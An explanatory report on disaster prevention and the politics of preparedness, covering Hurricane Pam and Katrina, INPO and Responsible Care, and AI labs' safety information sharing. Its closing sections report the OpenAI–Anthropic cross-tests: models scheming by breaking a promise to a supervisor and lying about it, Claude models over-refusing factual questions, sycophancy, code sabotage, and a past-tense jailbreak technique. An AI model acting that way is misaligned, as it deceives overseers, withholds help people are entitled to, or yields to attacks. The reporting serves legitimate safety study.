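These figures leave out a programme of grants to fire departments that grew rapidly after the attacks of September 2001 and mostly concerned terrorism. Including it raises preparedness spending to $3.55 per person in 2004, or 5 cents for every dollar spent on relief.

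In simplified form, the model of voting was

vote share = county + year + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote share,

where the vote share is that of the president's party, and damage and spending are logarithms of dollars per person (plus one). The county term removes lasting differences between places, and the year term removes nationwide swings. The model therefore shows whether the president's party did better than usual in counties where the government had spent more than usual.

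The estimate of *β*₂, the coefficient for relief, was 0.454, which means that raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote. Healy and Malhotra calculated that each extra vote cost $27,000 in relief. The estimate for preparedness was slightly negative (−0.136) and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the top of its 95% range, about 0.07, is less than a sixth of the estimate for relief. The relief result is less secure than an experimental result would be, because presidents influence where relief goes and counties that had supported the president's party received more of it. The model adjusts for this only by including the previous vote.

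They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending there over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in that spending, about $6.7 million nationally, reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is a saving of $7.37 per dollar spent. Flood defences last for years, so they also counted later savings, assuming 4% interest and 6% annual depreciation, which raised the estimate to about $15 per dollar. The $15 figure is widely quoted but imprecise, because the standard error implies that the saving in a single cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. It is also an average, and the next project the government funded would probably save less than the ones it had already chosen.

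Healy and Malhotra then examined why voters ignored such a good investment. Relief won votes only when it was paid to individuals, not when it funded something collective, such as clearing debris. Preparedness spending is almost entirely collective, with only 0.4% going to individuals. Confusion about which president deserved the credit is probably not the main explanation, because voters did not reward projects that started and finished within one presidential term. They also did not reward large projects more than small ones.

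Two studies from other countries fit this pattern. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) found that disasters reduced the chances of French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for them. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that a Mexico City programme to help households through water shortages won votes for the party that ran it. This was also prevention, but families received it directly and could notice the difference in their water supply.

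### Short-sighted, distrustful or uninformed

Healy and Malhotra called voters myopic, but Gailmard and Patty (2019) showed in *Preventing Prevention* that fully rational voters could behave in much the same way. In their formal model, voters do not know politicians' motives. They are certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

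An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose that 5 of every 20 politicians would steer flood-defence money to their friends, and always ask for it. The other 15 are honest and ask only if their town needs defences, which is true for 3 of them. Voters cannot judge the need. Of the 8 politicians who ask, 5 are dishonest, so voters do better to replace anyone who asks with a newcomer, who has only a one-in-four chance of being dishonest. Honest incumbents who foresee this will not ask even when their town needs defences. Dishonest ones who want to stay in office will not ask either. Voters then re-elect almost everybody, and towns that need defences remain unprotected.

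*Who Do You Trust?* (2023), an experiment by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and collaborators, tested whether people are this alert to politicians' motives. Leaders learned the cost of preventing a simulated disaster and reported it to the other players, who decided how much money to contribute. Leaders could exaggerate the cost. When the rules allowed leaders to profit from excess contributions, the other players trusted them less and gave less. In UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?*, Andrews gave the example of a small-town mayor in Oklahoma who embezzled $4 million of loosely defined prevention funds. She suggested that politicians commit such money to specific uses in advance.

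Later surveys cast doubt on the idea that voters are too short-sighted or too distrustful of government to support prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. It found that 69% would prioritise prevention and 20% relief, and that a majority chose prevention even among people with little trust in government. Respondents also rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. An experiment published in 2026, *Prevention or relief?*, likewise found that Americans who read about a fictional community at risk of flooding did not support relief more than prevention.

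These surveys told people what the government had done, but voters in a real election may never have heard of the levee that protects them, so they can prefer prevention and still fail to reward it. Gilens and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than about prevention, which gives legislators little reason to publicise prevention. The surveys are a weaker test of Gailmard and Patty's argument, because respondents who read that a governor spent money on prevention don't have to wonder whether it was really spent that way.

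Referendums provide some evidence of how people vote on the spending itself. Gilens and colleagues found that voters approved 9 of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness (82%) between 1990 and 2022, compared with 75% of state referendums generally. If one more of the 11 had failed, the approval rate for preparedness would have been below the general rate, and some of the votes followed a recent disaster.

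Living through a disaster may not be enough to correct voters' mistakes. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, surveyed 2,618 Americans and found that those who had lived through a disaster supported preparedness no more than those who had not. Telling people how much damage a project would prevent, or how little it would cost, did increase support.

A government can also try to make its preventive work more visible. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to plan with local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration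 cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the program had reportedly helped to limit.

### Planning for Hurricane Pam

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, behind levees that trap floodwater once it gets in. In September 1998, Hurricane Georges headed towards Louisiana but turned away at the last moment. The near miss prompted local, state and federal officials to start planning for a direct hit. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006) recounts what became of this planning in its chapter *Hurricane Pam*.

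Louisiana asked FEMA for planning money in August 2000 and at first got no response. A new FEMA director supported the idea the following year, and the agency paid a contractor $97,000 to study the danger. Work then stopped and started because of budget problems, arguments over its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security. When more money arrived in 2004, Louisiana had to spend it by the end of September. Planners normally write a plan and then test it with an exercise, but they had too little time, so they decided to hold the exercise first and write the plan from the results.

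State officials proposed 14 topics. FEMA considered this too expensive, and the state cut six, including evacuation before the storm, which FEMA witnesses said other plans already covered. Senator Susan Collins, the committee's chairman, said in the hearing *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006) that the state had also left out the possibility that the levees might break and not just overflow.

For eight days in July 2004, more than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations took part in an exercise based on a fictional hurricane named Pam. In the scenario, the storm flooded New Orleans, killed about 60,000 people and left hundreds of thousands needing rescue. Participants planned search and rescue, shelter, temporary housing, medical care, schools and debris removal. By 6 August, a contractor had turned their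 notes into a 120-page draft plan.

Up to this point, most participants had contributed little more than their time. The next steps required money, and progress slowed. FEMA postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel expenses. The workshop on transport did not take place until late July 2005. Participants reported that planning for buses and passengers was less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The group agreed that 600 buses and 1,200 drivers should be in position 50 hours before a hurricane arrived, but the contractor delivered the draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina made landfall.

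Katrina flooded New Orleans and devastated the Mississippi coast. More than 1,500 people died, and tens of thousands went without basic necessities for almost a week. Rescuers followed the unfinished Hurricane Pam plan in taking people to the nearest high ground, from which others were to move them to medical centres. The Senate committee judged this method only half successful. The Louisiana National Guard applied lessons from the Pam exercise about distributing food and water. The committee concluded that Pam had improved the response, and that finishing the plan earlier would have helped far more.

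### Who was supposed to provide the buses

Planners had known since at least 2002 that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport of their own. According to the Senate committee, all three levels of government understood the need for buses, but none followed through on arranging them. The timeline from the July workshop listed "Local/State/Federal" as the providers of buses, and the same three plus volunteers as the providers of drivers. Each could therefore assume that another would act, as the bystanders in Darley and Latané's experiment could. The buses also resembled a weakest-link good, since a city that supplied vehicles would achieve nothing if nobody supplied drivers.

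The normal order of response made matters worse. *Hurricane Katrina* explains that local government acts first, the state steps in when local resources run out, and federal agencies follow when the state's resources are, or are likely to be, insufficient. A catastrophe overwhelms the city and the state almost immediately, so a federal agency that waits its turn arrives too late. The White House's own February 2006 review found that federal command centres also had unclear and often overlapping roles.

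In *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate committee blamed Louisiana as well as Washington for the delays. It found that the state should have given more thought to filling the gaps in federal funding for Pam. The $15,000 for travel was a small sum for either government, but both treated it as a federal expense.

It was also unclear how far up responsibility went. Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the storm, said he had warned senior White House officials several times that the agency lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Senator Joseph Lieberman, the committee's senior Democrat, said a warning that the levees might break had reached the White House Situation Room at 1:47 on the morning of landfall. Three days later, President George W. Bush said he did not think anyone had anticipated the levees breaking. Lieberman complained that the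 committee could not find out what had happened to the warning. The White House, he said, had handed over only a small part of the documents the committee requested and had told officials at other agencies not to answer questions about the White House's role.

### The 2006 reform

Government Technology's *Hurricane Katrina Report and Recommendations Pass Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee* reported that the senators wanted to dissolve FEMA and replace it. Congress strengthened the agency instead. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 kept FEMA within the Department of Homeland Security but gave it back preparedness work that the department had moved elsewhere. The act made FEMA's head the president's principal adviser on emergency management and required that person to have relevant experience. It also allowed FEMA to send urgent help without waiting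 for a state to ask, which addressed one of the main weaknesses of the normal response process. American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee* reported that the department had named 27 federal officials in advance earlier that year so that states could train with them before the hurricane season.

The evidence that the law worked is mixed. Before Hurricane Gustav in 2008, authorities evacuated nearly two million people from southern Louisiana and took residents without cars out by bus and train. Katrina had struck only three years earlier, so they might have done the same without the law. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, FEMA acknowledged in its review that it had underestimated the island's needs in its planning.

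Spending figures show no sign of a shift towards preparedness. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent about $16 on relief for every dollar it spent on preparedness, calculated from Healy and Malhotra's averages. Bechtel and Mannino put the figure at about $30 for 1985 to 2010. Katrina relief explains some of the increase, so the comparison does not prove that the reform failed to change priorities.

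Katrina also complicates the claim that relief wins votes. The federal government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered news coverage of the chaotic first days better than the money that came later. If so, politicians do have a reason to prepare for disasters that will attract intense coverage, though that reason is strongest just after such a disaster.

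In November 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and the measure won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the work would not protect. In New Orleans, 30% of residents surveyed in late 2006 put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern, although part of the drop came from asking for one choice instead of two. Interest had also faded after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began improving the city's levees after that storm and was due to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

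## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

Interest in protecting New Orleans faded after each storm, long before engineers had finished the levees. Two American industries set up permanent programmes after their own disasters to keep companies working on prevention. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Both are forms of self-regulation, in which an industry sets and polices rules for its own members. INPO inspected plants and could penalise companies for bad results, while Responsible Care at first did neither.

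### How the nuclear institute works

After Three Mile Island, one badly run plant could ruin every operator, because another accident might turn the public against nuclear power as a whole. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. He concluded from more than a hundred interviews that safety practices had been appalling before the accident and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) did a great deal to change them. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American operators also share the cost of compensation for a very large accident, so they effectively insure each other, as the blogger Devanney observes.

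Each of the five firms in the earlier example could also be harmed by the others' failures, yet each was better off skipping its own precaution. So a shared threat can explain why operators wanted an inspectorate, but not why they would obey it.

INPO describes its methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects plants. Every company with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. Their dues provide most of its annual budget of about $110 million. About 375 people work there, some on loan from utilities for up to two years, and INPO expected to borrow another 650 for short assignments in 2025.

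An INPO team visits each plant about every two years, alternating between full peer reviews and smaller visits. A full review typically involves 18 to 25 experts. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance, training and fire protection, and compare what they find with standards that are often stricter than the law requires. INPO scores plants from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst, and presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person.

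Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that the chief executives of nuclear companies also met each other several times a year and had to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units and knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

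INPO also sends its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, and the results affect members' premiums. A large enough increase would work like the fine in the five-firm example. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

If a member will not fix a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can raise it with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. INPO cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. If INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

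### Peach Bottom

INPO's inspectors saw problems at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, more than two years before the NRC shut it down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter in January 1988 to a director of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric. Austin forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, with a note accepting responsibility (Austin, 1988).

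According to Pate, an evaluation in December 1984 found clear evidence of decline. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5, and Pate told the chief executive that the plant's standards were "unacceptably low". Managers reacted defensively. Pate sent another letter, had a small team check on progress and met the company's two top executives privately. The NRC was also pressing the company, and fined it $200,000 in June 1986 over a series of operator errors. That autumn, INPO improved the plant's score from 5 to 4.

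Late in 1986, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers told managers about the operators' behaviour and, when nothing improved, told the NRC. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) records that the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later, the NRC ordered the company to shut down one reactor within 36 hours. The other was already down for refuelling. In interviews with the company, witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

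The plant stayed shut for about two years. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the NRC's history. The agency also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 present and former operators, the first it had ever proposed for individual operators, according to the newspaper's *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*.

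Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's management. INPO inspected the plant again in September 1987 and returned its rating to 5. When the INPO team presented the results of a follow-up visit to headquarters in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

INPO had identified the problem early and correctly, but its worst score and repeated warnings to the chief executive did not solve it. The company had already authorised INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to the insurer, but that did not solve the problem either. The regulator's first fine also failed, and it was less than a thousandth of what the shutdown eventually cost. Peer pressure works on executives who care what their peers think, but a company that does not care may respond only to a penalty large enough to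 threaten its business.

### Fewer shutdowns, many possible causes

American plants as a group improved greatly. A common measure is the number of scrams, which are automatic emergency shutdowns of a reactor. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* counts more than 500 unplanned scrams in 1985 and about 50 in the 2007 fiscal year, when 104 reactors were operating. Events with serious safety implications fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1, and workers' total radiation dose fell by more than 80%. Much of the progress came early. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) cited an industry figure that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. INPO reported that scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows.

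It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare members with. The NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island. It stationed at least two inspectors permanently at each site, required immediate notice of serious events and staffed an operations centre around the clock. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, by the industry's trade body, NEI, credits the utilities' own culture, the NRC, INPO and a shift in regulation towards the most safety-significant problems. An INPO executive said in an interview with the American Nuclear Society, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), that the utilities deserved most of the credit. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more of the credit to protesters, who learned enough engineering and law to identify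 the faults of individual plants.

Operators also had a commercial reason to prevent scrams, because a reactor that shuts down unexpectedly stops producing electricity. After subtracting losses within its managers' control, the median plant could produce 82.6% of its maximum output in 1995 and more than 93% by the end of 2024. Because operators stood to gain, some of what INPO promoted was close to mutually beneficial coordination. The fall in scrams is therefore weaker evidence that INPO could persuade companies to take precautions that only cost them money.

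### Responsible Care

In the chemical industry, too, each company's reputation depended on how the others behaved. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, therefore required all of them to adopt its Responsible Care programme.

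The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, which covered pollution, worker safety, emergencies and dealings with customers and neighbours. The codes prescribed activities but not results. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never expelled one for falling short, partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

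A programme like this can go wrong if companies with poor records join to look respectable, or if members adopt the codes on paper but skip the expensive work. But shame in front of peers, new professional norms and shared technical advice might improve members' behaviour even without penalties. King and Lenox tested which of these effects was stronger.

They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The programme had 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996, and these owned about a third of the plants. By law, the plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox added up 246 chemicals for each plant:

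emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released × toxicity weight).

Each chemical's weight was the inverse of the amount that triggers an emergency report if spilled. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox used a regression to predict what a plant of a given size and line of business would emit in a given year. The difference between actual and predicted emissions measured how dirty the plant was for its type. They averaged these differences across each firm's plants and compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

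Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and then improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain, because the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That test is weak, since it can detect an effect of membership only through the few firms that joined or left after 1990. Neither test gave any sign that members improved faster.

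The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their previous rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside attention towards firms that had not joined. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Responsible Care may have achieved more than King and Lenox's study shows, because the study measured only emissions, and members may have reported theirs more carefully than other firms did.

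### Accidents, emissions and outside auditors

The record on accidents is better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect safety. To account for this, they used pressure from pollution regulators, which made companies more likely to join but, they assumed, did not directly affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. That figure is too high if regulatory pressure also made companies more careful in general. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, though even this would save $180 million a year.

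The opposite was true of pollution. Over the same years, members' plants released about 16% more, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants of other firms. Self-interest may explain the contrast. An explosion wrecks a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has good reason to copy a rival's method of preventing explosions even if nobody checks. Neighbours, however, bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

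In 2002, the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the programme, partly because, according to Quality Digest, progress had levelled off in some areas and critics were calling for independent oversight. From 2005, members had to be certified by outside auditors. This should have helped if the lack of independent checks had been the main weakness.

In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) compared members with other firms at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same period. Both studies could still have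 missed a small benefit.

Certification may have come too late to make much difference, because there may have been little left for auditors to add. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements by 2002, down from 87% in 1988. An audit also changes behaviour only if failing it has serious consequences. Andrew King has since argued that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He also wrote that his work with Lenox had helped Responsible Care to achieve its promise, which is hard to reconcile with the certification results.

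### Why INPO may have done better

Both industries had suffered a disaster, and in each, companies shared a reputation and came together to exchange advice, so these factors can't explain why INPO appears to have achieved more. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point to three differences. Nuclear power had fewer companies. Government regulation of electricity limited competition between them, so an operator that neglected safety had less to gain at the others' expense. The NRC also stood behind INPO, as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By 2000, INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member.

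King and Lenox therefore proposed that self-regulation needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The evidence since then fits a slightly stronger claim, that the sanctions must also be large. Outside auditors had no measurable effect on Responsible Care, and at Peach Bottom two informed bodies criticised the company for years before one of them imposed a severe penalty.

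The two industries differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. Weak competition may not be essential. INPO says that operators have kept sharing safety information in places where they now compete to sell electricity, though it has an interest in saying so. This matters for more competitive industries, including frontier AI, where companies have proposed their own standards body. When a presidential commission considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, not replace it.

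### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid from leaking coolant had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, even though the industry already had inspectors, insurers and a strong regulator. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the hole was four inches by five and six inches deep, and had reached the thin stainless steel liner. The liner held, so this was a near miss. Signs of the corrosion dated back to at least 1998.

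The industry had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993, according to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, but judged it unlikely because it expected operators to notice a leak before it did serious damage. The NRC agreed. An NRC task force later concluded that the near miss had been preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* summarises the task force's findings that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience, and that the NRC had not put together the information it already had. The buses in New Orleans were a similar case, in which several organisations shared a job that none of them completed.

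INPO's confidential report to operators on the incident was leaked to the *New York Times*. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), the report blamed the damage on a habit of putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might share it. The wish to keep a reactor running helps to explain the fall in scrams, but it can also make a plant less safe. An operator gains from fixing a fault that would stop the reactor next month, but cleaning and inspecting the lid keeps the reactor offline for longer and may reveal nothing. In 2003, INPO began sending teams to plants specifically to look at leaks from reactor cooling systems.

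### What secrecy buys

The public learned what INPO thought of Davis-Besse only because of the leak. INPO does not publish its scores or reports and expects members not to share them. People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out that it has received a 5, and outsiders have little basis for judging whether INPO's inspections are any good. INPO also has a motive to keep bad news private, because it exists partly to protect the industry's reputation.

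INPO replies that inspectors depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who would say less if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. Confidential reporting in aviation relies on the same argument. The secrecy is also only partial, since the NRC can watch some evaluations if the company agrees, receives some of INPO's data, and publishes its own information on plant performance.

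Peach Bottom offers some evidence both for and against confidentiality. INPO's private reports were blunt, and its inspectors might have softened them for publication. But confidentiality did not make the company's managers frank with INPO. In December 1987, they refused to show INPO the records of their own investigation into the sleeping operators. After Pate insisted, they allowed one INPO manager to read the files at the company's headquarters. He found seven inches of documents describing behaviour more widespread and more serious than the company had admitted.

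## Information sharing and joint testing among AI companies

Frontier AI developers also exchange safety information in confidence, though they have no inspectorate like INPO. Their main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum passes information between its members, publishes guidance on good practice and funds research. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), its executive director told a US House subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

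### What the Forum's members share

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, and the information shared about them includes who might be responsible and how they operate. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

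The companies took 20 months from the Forum's founding to agree even to this. For about a year, the Forum worked with their experts and lawyers to define what they could share and set up legal protections. It also tried some smaller exchanges, notifying researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. In May, it added in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) that the exchanges had led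 to concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document identifies a flaw, the company that reported it or the improvement that followed, so outsiders cannot check these claims.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, detecting attacks and training models to close known safety gaps. A company that learns of a dangerous ability in a rival's model may test its own models for the same ability, but may not use the information to improve a product. This rule must be hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget what they learn about a rival's achievements.

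Only members receive the information, and they do not include Elon Musk's company xAI or any Chinese developer. A warning about a jailbreak may therefore not reach every company whose models are vulnerable to it. In February 2026, the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this.

The Forum is also wary of linking the exchange to regulation. It argues that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, and that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reports. INPO's warnings are also confidential, but at Peach Bottom they achieved little until the regulator shut the plant down. The Forum may be right that confidentiality encourages companies to be frank, but frank warnings don't help if the company that receives them ignores them.

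### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) described its half of the work in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Its researchers tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API, the interface for software developers. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which were then the models behind ChatGPT. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

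OpenAI put its own models through the same tests for comparison. The table gives the main results.

| What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep a password in its hidden instructions secret | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Refuse 60 forbidden requests, each reworded in about 20 ways | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker |
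| Tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off did best |
| Answer factual questions without searching the web | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more errors |
| Resist scheming in 13 scenarios, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, with almost no difference between the two companies overall |

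Scheming here meant acting against instructions or lying about it afterwards. In one scenario, a model obtained a powerful tool by promising a supervisor not to use it, then faced a situation where using it would produce a much better outcome.

The small gap between the companies on forbidden requests may not be real. Another AI model graded the answers, and OpenAI's researchers concluded from reading a large selection of the apparent failures that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked subtler ones as failures, and the Claude models tended to give the subtler kind. A company that tests only its own models might not notice that its grader has become tuned to their style.

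The factual questions also show why a single score can mislead. On one set, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. The Claude models gave fewer wrong answers because they attempted fewer questions, and Sonnet 4 refused 81% of the questions about music. OpenAI recommended that Anthropic work on this. It also found that the Claude models were most vulnerable to jailbreaks that put a harmful request in the past tense, such as asking which tactics for promoting racism used to be effective.

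Anthropic's tests mostly confirmed that OpenAI had been working on the right problems. They found OpenAI's models too willing to help with misuse and prone to sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI was already trying to reduce both and said that GPT-5, launched in early August, was much better. The results also supported its view that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are generally safer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that both companies found general chat models such as GPT-4.1 more open to misuse. Some of Anthropic's tests, including those on whistleblowing, covered situations OpenAI didn't usually test.

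The exercise carried little risk for either company. Both tested models that the public could already use, so no result could have delayed a launch. OpenAI did not submit GPT-5, which was still unreleased, and the companies published the results on 27 August, about three weeks after GPT-5 came out.

OpenAI and Anthropic still guarded their commercial interests after testing each other's models. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude shortly after the tests. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which prohibit using Claude to improve competing products. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI's programmers had allegedly used Claude while building new GPT models. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech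 Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise. They can still test each other's public models without an arrangement, and researchers linked to Anthropic had already reported on misbehaviour in models from across the industry. Their paper *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. However, outside testers need the developer's help to relax the safeguards around a model. OpenAI found that shared testing software and common standards would make another round easier, and suggested that government institutes in the United States and Britain were well placed to provide them.

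### Copying by competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make a smaller version of their own model. It becomes adversarial when a competitor collects the answers on a large scale in breach of the teacher model's terms of service.

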